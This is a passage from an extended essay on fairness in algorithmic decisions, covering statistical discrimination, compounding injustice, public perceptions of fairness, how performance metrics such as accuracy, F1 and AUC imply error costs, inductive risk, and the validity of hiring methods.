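Some stereotypes are wrong, and objecting to them requires no moral theory. In the earlier example of a job test, an applicant who scored 80 got an estimate of 70 because her group averaged 60. An employer who wrongly believes that the group averages 50 will give her an estimate of 65. Economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. Better records would correct this five-point error.

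People often have poor evidence for the stereotypes they use. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) considers a restaurant manager who believes from experience that gay teenagers are rowdy. He may have met too few of them, or remember only the rowdy ones. The belief is also vague. It could mean that most gay teenagers are rowdy, or only that they are rowdy more often than other teenagers. The second claim could be true even if nine in ten gay teenagers are quiet.

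Fitting a system to good records can correct an employer's mistaken hunches about groups. But Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, points out that injustice can make the data wrong, as when managers underrate women. It can also shape the facts that accurate data record, as when unfair school funding leaves pupils with fewer skills. Hellman expects the first problem to shrink as people collect data more carefully, but the second would remain even in perfect data.

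### Judging people as individuals

A duty to judge people as individuals, taken literally, rules out far too much. Beeghly gives the example of a lost five-year-old in a supermarket who sees someone in uniform, takes them for a shop worker and expects help. The child judges a stranger by group membership and does nothing wrong. Beeghly also quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote that the supposed wrong in relying on sound but imperfect generalisations "may not even be plausible".

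Under the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's narrower definition, an employer treats an applicant as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. The young woman could then complain if the employer ignored her ten years in her last job. But her sex is also relevant information if it improves the prediction. A hiring system that used sex alongside the other relevant information could therefore meet this definition, while one that left sex out might not.

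Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also accepts generalisation, but asks that it respect people's autonomy. As Beeghly explains his account, an employer must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how an applicant has shaped her own life, and must not treat her choices as if she had no say in them. An employer can predict that a woman will probably take a career break and still meet the second condition, but not if the employer assumes that her biology compels her to take one.

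Some scores may fall short of the first of these conditions. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) compares ordinary prediction models with models that use only background facts, such as a person's place of birth and parents' education. The background models predicted nearly as well. This suggests that a system trained for accuracy may gain little from evidence about people's choices, though it does not prove that the ordinary models ignored those choices, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The paper calls it misleading to describe a score based mainly on background as individualised.

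Beeghly thinks both definitions miss some clear wrongs. She imagines a man who grew up in a closed sect and believes that gay people are degenerates. He passes gay protesters on a bus and has no chance to learn anything about them. He uses all the information reasonably available to him and may even accept that they make their own choices, yet he still wrongs them. She concludes that failing to treat people as individuals is sometimes wrong, but only because of a deeper wrong, such as disrespect.

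### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman finds a deeper wrong when the data reflect a past injustice. Her first example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices by risk will charge Amy more. Hellman argues that the insurer compounds the injustice, because it uses the abuse as its reason for acting and makes the harm worse. In her second example, Aliyah lacks job skills because her school received an unfairly small share of public money. An employer who rejects her for poor skills also compounds an injustice, although it is less responsible than the state that underfunded the school.

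Hellman treats this as a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. In hiring, she accepts that it may help only candidates who are slightly less skilled than their competitors. In Amy's case, she thinks it is strong enough that the insurer should not charge more. If only one insurer followed this advice, it could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so Hellman suggests that a law may be necessary. Many American states have passed one.

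Changing the features a model uses may not help. Hellman describes Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender that replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status may still penalise him for that discrimination, because it could have damaged all three. Nobody can be sure how much of such a pattern comes from injustice. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to object is weaker when the link to injustice is less likely.

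In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) doubts that the history matters in this way. Suppose a state refuses early release to prisoners whose personality tests suggest they will be violent, and one prisoner has such a personality because of childhood abuse. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

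The same question arises about Aliyah. Another applicant may lack the same skills because of a long childhood illness. Hellman's principle gives only Aliyah a claim, although Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. In her reply to Eidelson, she suggested that her intuitions and his may simply differ. His objection seems strong when a job really needs the missing skills, but it is weaker when the employer could teach them in a month, because the employer then has little reason to reject Aliyah for what her school failed to teach her.

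### Errors that fall on the same people

Eidelson's own objection concerns the future effects of acting on such generalisations. He argues that when advantages follow race or sex, they produce harms that the same amount of inequality would not produce if it were spread at random. Low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling, as in Arrow's model. The friends and neighbours of its members are often disadvantaged too, so fewer of them can pass on a job lead or lend money. A selection process that strengthens this pattern does harm even if it misjudges nobody.

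Imperfect prediction worsens the underrepresentation of disadvantaged groups among top performers. Members of a disadvantaged group who would perform very well tend to have records less like those of other top performers, so Eidelson expects them to be even scarcer among the predicted best than among the actual best. This is consistent with the way uncertain scores move towards group averages.

People also object because the errors can fall repeatedly on the same individuals. Suppose a bank, a landlord and an employer each wrongly reject 20% of the suitable people who apply to them. If their errors are unrelated, about 8 in 1,000 suitable people who apply to all three will be wrongly rejected by all three. If all three rely on the same misleading fact, such as living in a poor neighbourhood, the number could be as high as 200, even though each system would look just as accurate as before.

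Eidelson agrees that it is worse to burden people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, but he treats this concern as secondary. It applies to anyone who is badly off, so it does not explain why race and sex deserve special protection. An employer might also help the poorest people more by hiring for profit and giving the extra money away, since the poorest people are rarely the ones who narrowly miss being hired.

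### Worse predictions for disadvantaged groups

These arguments all concern decisions, but Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a prediction can itself be unjust, however it is used. Their principle, as stated in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), is that a system is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. The same gap in performance is more troubling when the group with the worse predictions has suffered greater injustice.

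Suppose a disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants and has an error rate of 30%, while everyone else has a rate of 10%. A redesigned system would change these rates to 25% and 11%. The overall error rate would rise from 12% to 12.4%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would keep the old system. Lazar and Stone's principle seems to favour the new one, because the disadvantaged group's error rate would fall by five percentage points while everyone else's would rise by only one.

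The trade-off looks worse when errors are counted in people instead of percentage points. Among 1,000 applicants, the new system would make 5 fewer errors about the disadvantaged group and 9 more about everybody else. Whether that loss is disproportionate depends on how much more an error matters when it affects someone whose group has suffered injustice. Unlike strict equality, the principle gives a developer no reason to make predictions worse for one group when nobody else benefits.

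### The case for using the information

Schauer's defence of generalisation also applies to hiring. An employer who selects by degree or test score is generalising, because some people with good degrees are bad at the job. An employer who refused to generalise would have to choose applicants at random. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) makes a similar argument about predicting crime. Leaving out features linked to race is superficial at best and can be counterproductive, it argues, because all prediction uses the past to guess the future.

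Leaving out useful information can hurt the people the omission is meant to protect. In Zink and colleagues' study, leaving out race made cancer predictions worse. Eidelson gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's cautious criteria lead to very few loans for Black applicants, but under looser criteria many of the new borrowers would default and lose their homes. If the looser criteria left Black applicants worse off as a group, his own argument would favour the cautious ones.

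Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, add that fixing one kind of unfairness often creates another. They imagine a court choosing between three tools for predicting which defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second removes that difference but makes slightly more errors about every group. The third avoids both problems but needs more sensitive personal data. They argue that where the law sets no clear priority, a tool should count as fair enough if its makers have weighed such trade-offs carefully, though a defendant might reasonably question whether the makers should be the ones to weigh them.

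These points refute the claim that generalising is always wrong, which neither Hellman nor Eidelson makes. An employer can rely on applicants' test scores and still refuse to consider their sex, because the two generalisations have different histories and effects. The lending example is harder to answer because it depends on what happens to the borrowers. A bank would need evidence about defaults and foreclosures to defend its criteria this way.

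### What people consider unfair

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans to rate how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that the COMPAS software collects about defendants when deciding who could go free on bail before trial. The table gives the answers of the 196 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The other 380 came from a more representative panel, whose members ranked the kinds of information similarly but disagreed more among themselves.

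| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
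| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Most respondents objected to five of the ten, although none of these names a protected group. When asked for their reasons in a separate set of questions, people mentioned relevance in 74% of their answers, far more often than discrimination. This may explain why education came last, since school grades seem remote from a bail decision. People would probably accept them more readily in hiring. Among protected characteristics, people found it more unfair to use race or political affiliation than age or health, according to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021).

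Much of the disagreement was about facts. Grgić-Hlača's team asked respondents to rate eight properties of each feature, such as whether it was relevant, whether a person could change it and whether it could cause someone to break bail. The team then used the same formula for every respondent to predict from these ratings whether they would call the feature fair. The formula was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting "fair". So people seem to weigh the properties in similar ways but disagree about which features have them, especially when the properties involve cause and effect. Research could settle some of those disputes. However, people may call a feature irrelevant because they already dislike it, so the ratings may partly be justifications.

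In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would give up accuracy for equality. In the first study, 1,975 adults each made 12 choices between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. The "equal treatment" algorithm ignored group membership but made more errors about women, people of colour or people with disabilities. The "equal impact" algorithm removed this difference in errors but was less accurate overall. The second study gave 594 people figures for loans to men and women, and excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension test.

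| Accuracy given up | Chose equal impact, first study | Chose equal impact, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not asked | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not asked | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | excluded after a misprint |

Larger gaps between groups increased support for equal impact. In the second study, 29% chose it when the share of qualified applicants wrongly refused a loan differed by 4 percentage points between men and women, and 73% chose it when the share differed by 20. Support also differed greatly by party. In the first study, Democrats chose equal impact 66% of the time, independents 54% and Republicans 33%. Women chose it 62% of the time and men 49%, while Black respondents chose it 66% of the time and white respondents 54%. Age had no clear effect.

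In the loan example with a 20-point gap, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15% of both. If there were as many qualified women as men, both algorithms would wrongly refuse the same total number of people, and the equal impact algorithm would be less accurate only because it lent to more people who would not repay. Respondents might have answered differently if it had been less accurate because it refused more people who would repay.

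Participants in the second study were also told that the unequal results could come from historical bias in the data. The study therefore cannot show how people would judge unequal results that they knew came from accurate data.

A bank can use surveys to learn which rules its customers would accept, but a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority. Answers also change with the guidance people receive. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) asked people to choose a fairness measure for an agency that offers job coaching. Those who first received a framework for thinking about benefits and harms chose different measures from those who did not.

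Survey results also depend on who is asked. Dong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in Britain and the United States about using AI to decide welfare claims faster but less accurately. The public generally accepted a modest loss of accuracy. Benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI in the system, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness.

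## How a performance metric sets the price of each error

Mourali's surveys asked people how much accuracy they would give up for more equal results. But accuracy already involves a judgement about people's interests, because it counts wrongly accepting someone and wrongly rejecting someone as equally bad. An employer who thinks one of these errors is worse should use a different cutoff, which changes who gets an interview. Other performance metrics, the numbers developers use to train, compare or judge a system, also give a weight to each kind of error, often without anyone having chosen it.

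### From a price to a cutoff

Suppose an employer must decide whether to interview an applicant whose chance of being suitable is p. Interviewing an unsuitable person wastes an interview, and rejecting a suitable person misses a good worker. The expected cost of interviewing is (1 − p) times the cost of a wasted interview, and the expected cost of rejecting is p times the cost of a miss. Interviewing is therefore the cheaper choice when p is above this cutoff:

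cutoff = cost of a wasted interview / (cost of a wasted interview + cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a wasted interview, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a wasted interview is four times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 80%. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If 35% of the people who score 20% are in fact suitable, an employer using these scores will reject people it should have interviewed.

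Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the same rule to work out what people assume when they choose a metric. They write c for the false positive's share of the two costs, so that c is also the best cutoff, and define:

expected cost = c × share of all cases wrongly accepted + (1 − c) × share of all cases wrongly rejected

When c is 1/2, the expected cost is half the error rate, which gives:

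accuracy = 1 − 2 × expected cost

Maximising accuracy therefore minimises the harm from errors only when both kinds of error are equally harmful. Flores and colleagues think this is rare. In criminal sentencing, wrongful imprisonment would have to be exactly as bad as wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients differ in how they weigh these harms.

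Researchers still rely on accuracy, even though it gives both kinds of error equal weight. Flores's team used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to analyse how 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 evaluated yes-or-no predictions. Accuracy was the most common metric, with a share of more than 50%, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and even at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. Papers that compare methods on a public dataset may not involve a real decision, so these figures don't show how often employers or courts rely on accuracy.

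### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and a system with calibrated scores sorts them into four bands. Of these applicants, 405 belong to a group that the system scores less favourably.

| Share suitable | Applicants | Suitable applicants | Applicants from the less favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 30 |
| 25% | 300 | 75 | 120 |
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 250 |

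The employer can interview nobody, everybody, or everyone down to a certain band, and the next table gives the results of each choice. The total cost counts each wasted interview as 1 and each missed suitable person as 4. The impact ratio is the less favoured group's selection rate divided by the other group's.

| Who gets an interview | Suitable people missed | Interviews wasted | Accuracy | Total cost | Impact ratio |
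|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 185 | 0 | 81.5% | 740 | – |
| Top band (50 people) | 155 | 20 | 82.5% | 640 | 0.16 |
| Top two bands (200) | 95 | 110 | 79.5% | 490 | 0.31 |
| Top three bands (500) | 20 | 335 | 64.5% | 415 | 0.66 |
| Everybody (1,000) | 0 | 815 | 18.5% | 815 | 1.00 |

The most accurate choice is to interview only the top band. This misses 155 of the 185 suitable people and is only one percentage point more accurate than rejecting everyone. Only 1.2% of the less favoured group get interviews, compared with 7.6% of the other group, so the impact ratio is 0.16.

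If missing a suitable applicant is four times as bad as a wasted interview, the cutoff is 20% and the employer should interview the top three bands. The employer then finds 165 of the 185 suitable people, and the impact ratio rises to 0.66, still below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Accuracy falls to 64.5%, so anyone who judged the system by accuracy would think it much worse than rejecting every applicant.

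The scores are the same in every row, and the employer has not used anyone's group membership. If the same share of each group is suitable within each band, the most accurate rule gives an interview to 5% of suitable people in the less favoured group and 21% in the other. The lower cutoff raises these figures to 82% and 92%. The less favoured group gains so much because more than half of its suitable members are in the 25% band. If most of them were in the 4% band, the lower cutoff would do little for them.

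The employer doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a wasted interview. Interviewing the top three bands is best whenever a miss is between 3 and 24 times as bad, and interviewing the top two is best when it is between 1.5 and 3 times as bad. But people may disagree about whose harm to count. When suitable applicants far outnumber the jobs, missing one of them may do the employer almost no harm, even though that person loses a chance of the job.

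### What other metrics assume

Developers often use a metric called F1 when positive cases are rare. It combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value, which they usually call precision:

F1 = 2 × suitable people shortlisted / (people shortlisted + suitable people)

Interviewing one more applicant, whose chance of being suitable is p, adds 2p on average to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore rises only if p is more than half of F1's current value. Among the 1,000 applicants, F1 is highest, at 0.48, when the employer interviews the top three bands. The cutoff is then 24%, as if a miss were just over three times as bad as a wasted interview. A better system might reach an F1 of 0.8, which would raise the cutoff to 40%, as if a miss were only 1.5 times as bad. F1 would give a miss about half as much weight because the predictions had improved, even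 though missing a good worker did just as much harm as before.

Precision among the top K measures what share of the K highest-scoring people are suitable. Flores and colleagues recommend it when a decision-maker must fill a fixed number of places, such as beds in intensive care. Every system then selects the same number of people, so the one that finds the largest number of suitable people also wastes the fewest places, however bad a miss is compared with a wasted place. But an employer usually decides how many interviews to hold. If it held 200, it would interview people with a 40% chance of being suitable and turn away people with a 25% chance, which makes sense only if missing a suitable person is between 1.5 and 3 times as bad as wasting an interview.

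AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a random suitable person scores higher than a random unsuitable one, counting ties as half. It is about 0.79 for the 1,000 applicants, whichever bands the employer interviews. Flores and colleagues describe a result by the statistician David Hand showing that AUC still involves the costs of errors. When scores are calibrated, AUC depends on the average expected cost over many cost ratios, and the weight of each ratio depends on how many people have the matching score.

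Half of the 1,000 applicants score 4%, which is the right cutoff if a miss is 24 times as bad as a wasted interview. Judging the system by AUC therefore gives half of the weight to that ratio. Only 5% of the weight goes to the case where a wasted interview is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, which corresponds to a score of 60%. AUC would weight the ratios differently for a system that spread its scores differently.

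The Brier score is the average squared error of the scores. Up to a constant factor, it equals the expected cost averaged evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1. This puts about 41% of the weight on cost ratios at which a miss is between 1 and 10 times as bad as a wasted interview, and 8% on ratios between 10 and 100. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily and gives these two ranges equal weight, so it suits decisions where one kind of error could be disastrous.

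Some medical researchers objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no doctor would accept. For a lymph node biopsy, for example, the relevant cutoffs for the probability of disease might run from 5% to 20%, which means that a missed disease is 4 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Flores and colleagues answer with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a chosen range of cost ratios, which people may be able to agree on even if they can't agree on a single ratio.

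### The dispute over AUC

AUC became popular in the 1990s partly because researchers did not want to specify how serious each kind of error was, according to Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) in *The Misuse of AUC*. Critics had complained that accuracy treated all errors as equally serious and worked badly when one outcome was rare, but the errors' true seriousness seemed unknown or too hard to measure. Developers of risk assessments now typically use AUC to choose a model and only then pick its cutoffs. Kwegyir-Aggrey's team argues that this order hides a policy question, because people who later debate the cutoffs have to take the model for granted. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing, arguments about the software's accuracy relied on AUC.

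They also show that a higher AUC need not mean higher accuracy. In one of their examples, two models rank the same ten people, five of whom are positive cases. The first has an AUC of 0.88 but gets only eight people right at its best cutoff. The second has an AUC of 0.84 and gets nine right. It ranks one negative case above four of the five positive ones, which lowers its AUC considerably but counts as a single error in its accuracy.

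AUC is also a poor guide to how often a positive prediction is correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, considers a tool with an AUC of about 0.70. If the base rate is 50%, roughly 70% of the people it flags as high-risk are true positives. That share falls to 25% at a base rate of 10%, and to 10% at a base rate of 3%.

Calculating AUC separately for each group can also miss a disparity. Suppose again that, within each band of the 1,000 applicants, the same share of each group is suitable. AUC is then nearly the same for both groups, at 0.77 within the less favoured group and 0.78 within the other. But counting ties as half, a suitable person from the less favoured group outranks an unsuitable person from the other group only 65% of the time, while a suitable person from the other group outranks an unsuitable person from the less favoured group 87%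 of the time.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that any metric used alone has most of these faults. Accuracy, for example, doesn't reveal unequal treatment of groups either. They object to treating a disagreement between AUC and accuracy as evidence against AUC, because accuracy handles rare outcomes badly and gives both kinds of error the same weight. They also point out that people outside machine learning often use "accuracy" to mean any kind of predictive success, so someone who calls AUC a measure of accuracy in a public report may not be confusing the two metrics.

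Baker's team accepts that an AUC above 0.7 is not good enough for every purpose. If a college wants to help the 5% of students most likely to fail a course, a model's performance at a cutoff that flags 90% of students hardly matters. For such cases, they suggest a partial AUC, which covers only a limited range of cutoffs. They prefer a range to a single cutoff because the population may change and an organisation may offer several kinds of help with different costs. They also recommend reporting several metrics, but note that a developer who has to choose one model needs a single number to rank the candidates.

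The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend choosing a metric to suit the context and acknowledge the standard criticisms of accuracy, so replacing AUC with accuracy would not follow their advice. Baker and colleagues are right that this change could make decisions worse. But when they describe AUC as considering all cutoffs equally, they leave out Hand's result. AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, which does not mean it gives equal weight to all cost ratios, and the organisation using the model usually chose neither weighting.

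### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s over whether scientists should keep moral values out of their conclusions. Many believed they should, but Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject the hypothesis. According to Rudner, that depends on how bad a mistake would be, so people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

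Later philosophers called this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Rudner's argument applies even to a perfect scientist. He did not rest it on the familiar points that scientists have prejudices and choose which problems to study. His opponents could accept those points and reply that a perfect scientist would ignore the prejudices, and that choosing a problem comes before the science. He also quoted a statistics textbook's admission that the usual significance levels, such as 5%, had become standard without any rigid theoretical justification. The 50% cutoff is justified, but only for people who think both errors are equally bad.

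Jeffrey (1956) reached the opposite conclusion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should report probabilities and not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, and a doctor may want to give it to a child while a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence that the vaccine is safe could be strong enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply declares it safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own values.

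Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not claim to have, and it did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. But he thought that these difficulties, even if they defeated his own view, would not make Rudner's tenable.

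Machine learning fits Jeffrey's picture better than textbook physics does, because most systems produce a probability before anyone makes a decision. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, still argues that Rudner's point applies. A system that recognises human shapes could be acceptable for switching on office lights even if it is wrong 30% of the time, but a self-driving car needs one that is nearly perfect. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, likewise argues that designing software to predict reoffending requires trade-offs that reflect values and can affect some people much more than others.

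Engineers can also build values into a model during training, instead of waiting to adjust the cutoff, for example by counting each missed suitable person as four errors. Two banks could then train different models on the same records if one was mainly worried about bad loans and the other about losing good customers. Leaving out such weights is also a choice, because it treats the two errors as equally serious.

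Some critics think these arguments go too far. Dressel's *Inductive risk* considers an ideal scientist who follows the rules of probability perfectly, and concludes that the argument does not force this scientist to make moral judgements in a way that refutes the ideal of value-free science. Dressel also takes the reasons for that ideal seriously. Scientists who build their values into their results may be making other people's decisions for them, and may come to believe what they would like to be true. Even so, Dressel argues that the ideal scientist sometimes ought to use moral values and can do so without either problem. The worry about making other people's decisions seems especially relevant to an engineer who leaves a cutoff at 50% without telling the employer.

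Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* disputes a different argument of Johnson's, that nobody can cleanly separate the values that help people find the truth from social and political ones. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to recognise both kinds of reason for a design. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits. They gave it a structure suited to images because they knew something about shapes, which is a reason concerned with accuracy. They also had a practical reason, with no obvious social motive, for training it to reduce squared error, because their training method could not directly minimise the number of misread digits. Sterkenburg doesn't assess the argument from inductive risk, but agrees that the evidence alone cannot dictate how to measure error, even when the choice is simply to count mistakes.

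### Whether reporting probabilities is enough

A developer could follow Jeffrey's advice by supplying only calibrated scores and letting the employer choose the cutoff. Northpointe's guide to COMPAS describes a similar arrangement. As Johnson explains, the guide divides the handling of a case into five steps and uses the software only in the first, when staff assess the person. In later steps, staff interpret the result and plan what to do. The same score could help one judge decide about bail and another decide who should receive support to avoid reoffending.

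This division of labour works when the score is ideal, meaning that it equals each person's true chance given the data. The same scores then suit every user, however they weigh one kind of error against the other, and each user only has to choose a cutoff. Real systems fall short of this ideal, so developers have to decide which shortcomings matter most.

Suppose an employer can choose between two imperfect systems for the 1,000 applicants. System A cannot tell the top two bands apart and gives all 200 people in them a score of 45%. System B cannot tell the bottom two bands apart and gives all 800 people in them a score of about 12%. Both systems are calibrated.

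| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 45%, 25%, 4% | 60%, 40%, 12% |
| Highest accuracy | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Lowest total cost if a miss is four times as bad | 415 | 490 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.132 |

An employer that considers both errors equally bad should choose System B, because System A gives nobody a score above 50% and so cannot do better than rejecting everyone. An employer that thinks a miss is four times as bad should choose System A, which can find the suitable people in the 25% band. A developer who picks one system by accuracy and reports only its probabilities has favoured the first employer. If the second employer receives System B, it cannot recover the information System A would have provided by moving the cutoff.

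Johnson gives other reasons for doubt. Most systems do more than report probabilities; they automatically sort, label or reject people. Even when a person makes the final decision, the score may carry great authority. Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often widening sentencing disparities for marginalised groups. But Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey's defenders have in mind, and leaves open whether it could keep values out of its probabilities.

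Reporting probabilities is still better than reporting only a yes or no, because it lets an employer see and change how much weight a miss gets. But the probabilities depend on the developer's earlier choices, including which label to predict. The employer also chooses the cutoff, although applicants bear much of the harm from a wrong rejection.

### Asking people for the cost ratio

Few people could say offhand how many wasted interviews are as bad as missing one suitable person, so in metric elicitation they compare possible results instead. In the example, interviewing the top two bands misses 95 suitable people and wastes 110 interviews, while interviewing the top three misses 20 and wastes 335. The second option avoids 75 misses but wastes 225 more interviews. Someone who prefers it must think a miss is more than three times as bad as a wasted interview.

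Each answer rules out some cost ratios, and the next question can divide the remaining range. If each question halves the range of possible cutoffs, ten questions narrow it from 100 percentage points to about 0.1. This assumes that people answer consistently and that every miss matters equally. People who also care about the gap between groups would need to answer further questions that compare results with different impact ratios.

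Mourali's second survey did something similar for loans, and its results suggest that a typical respondent would give up between 5 and 10 points of accuracy for equal impact. But guidance changed people's choices in Kandul's study, so whoever designs the questions may influence how much accuracy people seem willing to give up.

The organisation must also decide whom to ask. In medicine, a patient can sometimes apply their own cost ratio to their own treatment, but job applicants cannot set their own cutoffs because almost all would choose to be interviewed. People unaffected by a decision may also misjudge what the affected people want, as non-claimants did in Dong's survey about welfare.

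The way the employer combines the answers also affects the result. Suppose recruiters think the two errors are equally bad, and applicants think a miss is nine times as bad as the other error. Averaging the two ratios gives five to one, which sets the cutoff at 17%, and 500 people get interviews. Averaging the two groups' preferred cutoffs, 50% and 10%, gives a cutoff of 30%, and 200 people get interviews. The impact ratio is 0.66 with the first method and 0.31 with the second, so the employer should choose a method before it collects the answers.

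## What hiring systems are trained to predict

The example of 1,000 applicants gave the share of suitable people in each band, which no real employer knows. A company's records show whom it interviewed, how managers rated the people it hired and how long those hires stayed. A hiring system has to learn to predict one of these outcomes as a stand-in for suitability, and each depends on somebody's judgement or circumstances. Employers also can't predict performance very well, whichever method they use.

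### How well employers can predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues published a reanalysis that lowered most of those figures, which they explain and update in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

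| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Validity exceeded in 90% of settings | White applicants' average lead over Black applicants, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
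| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. Biodata are questions about a person's past, with weights chosen because they predicted performance among earlier employees. This makes biodata similar to machine-learned screening, though older.

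The revision concerns range restriction. Researchers can only measure performance among people who got the job, and those people's scores vary less than applicants' scores. If a test has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires the top fifth by that test alone, the correlation among the people hired is only about 0.2. Researchers therefore adjust their results upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had given the test to existing employees, whom the firm had usually chosen in some other way, so range restriction was probably small. Earlier reviews applied the large adjustment to these studies too.

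For ability tests, the estimate has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century and puts the validity at 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Not everyone accepts the lower figures, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the tests. Other critics have pointed out that range restriction can also matter among existing employees. Sackett's team agrees, but says it matters only if the firm chose those employees by something very similar to the test and hired a tenth of applicants or fewer.

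Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for six methods combined, and 0.56 if the ability test is given no weight.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means for individuals

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and the employer hopes to hire the 20 who would perform best. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker | How many of the best 20 workers the employer hires |
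|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 6 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 10 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.4, which is about the best that any single method achieves, the employer finds twice as many of the best workers as it would by lottery. But it still rejects 12 of the best workers and hires 12 other people instead. It judges roughly 75 of the 100 applicants correctly, fewer than if it rejected everybody. About a third of the people who score one standard deviation above average would be below-average workers.

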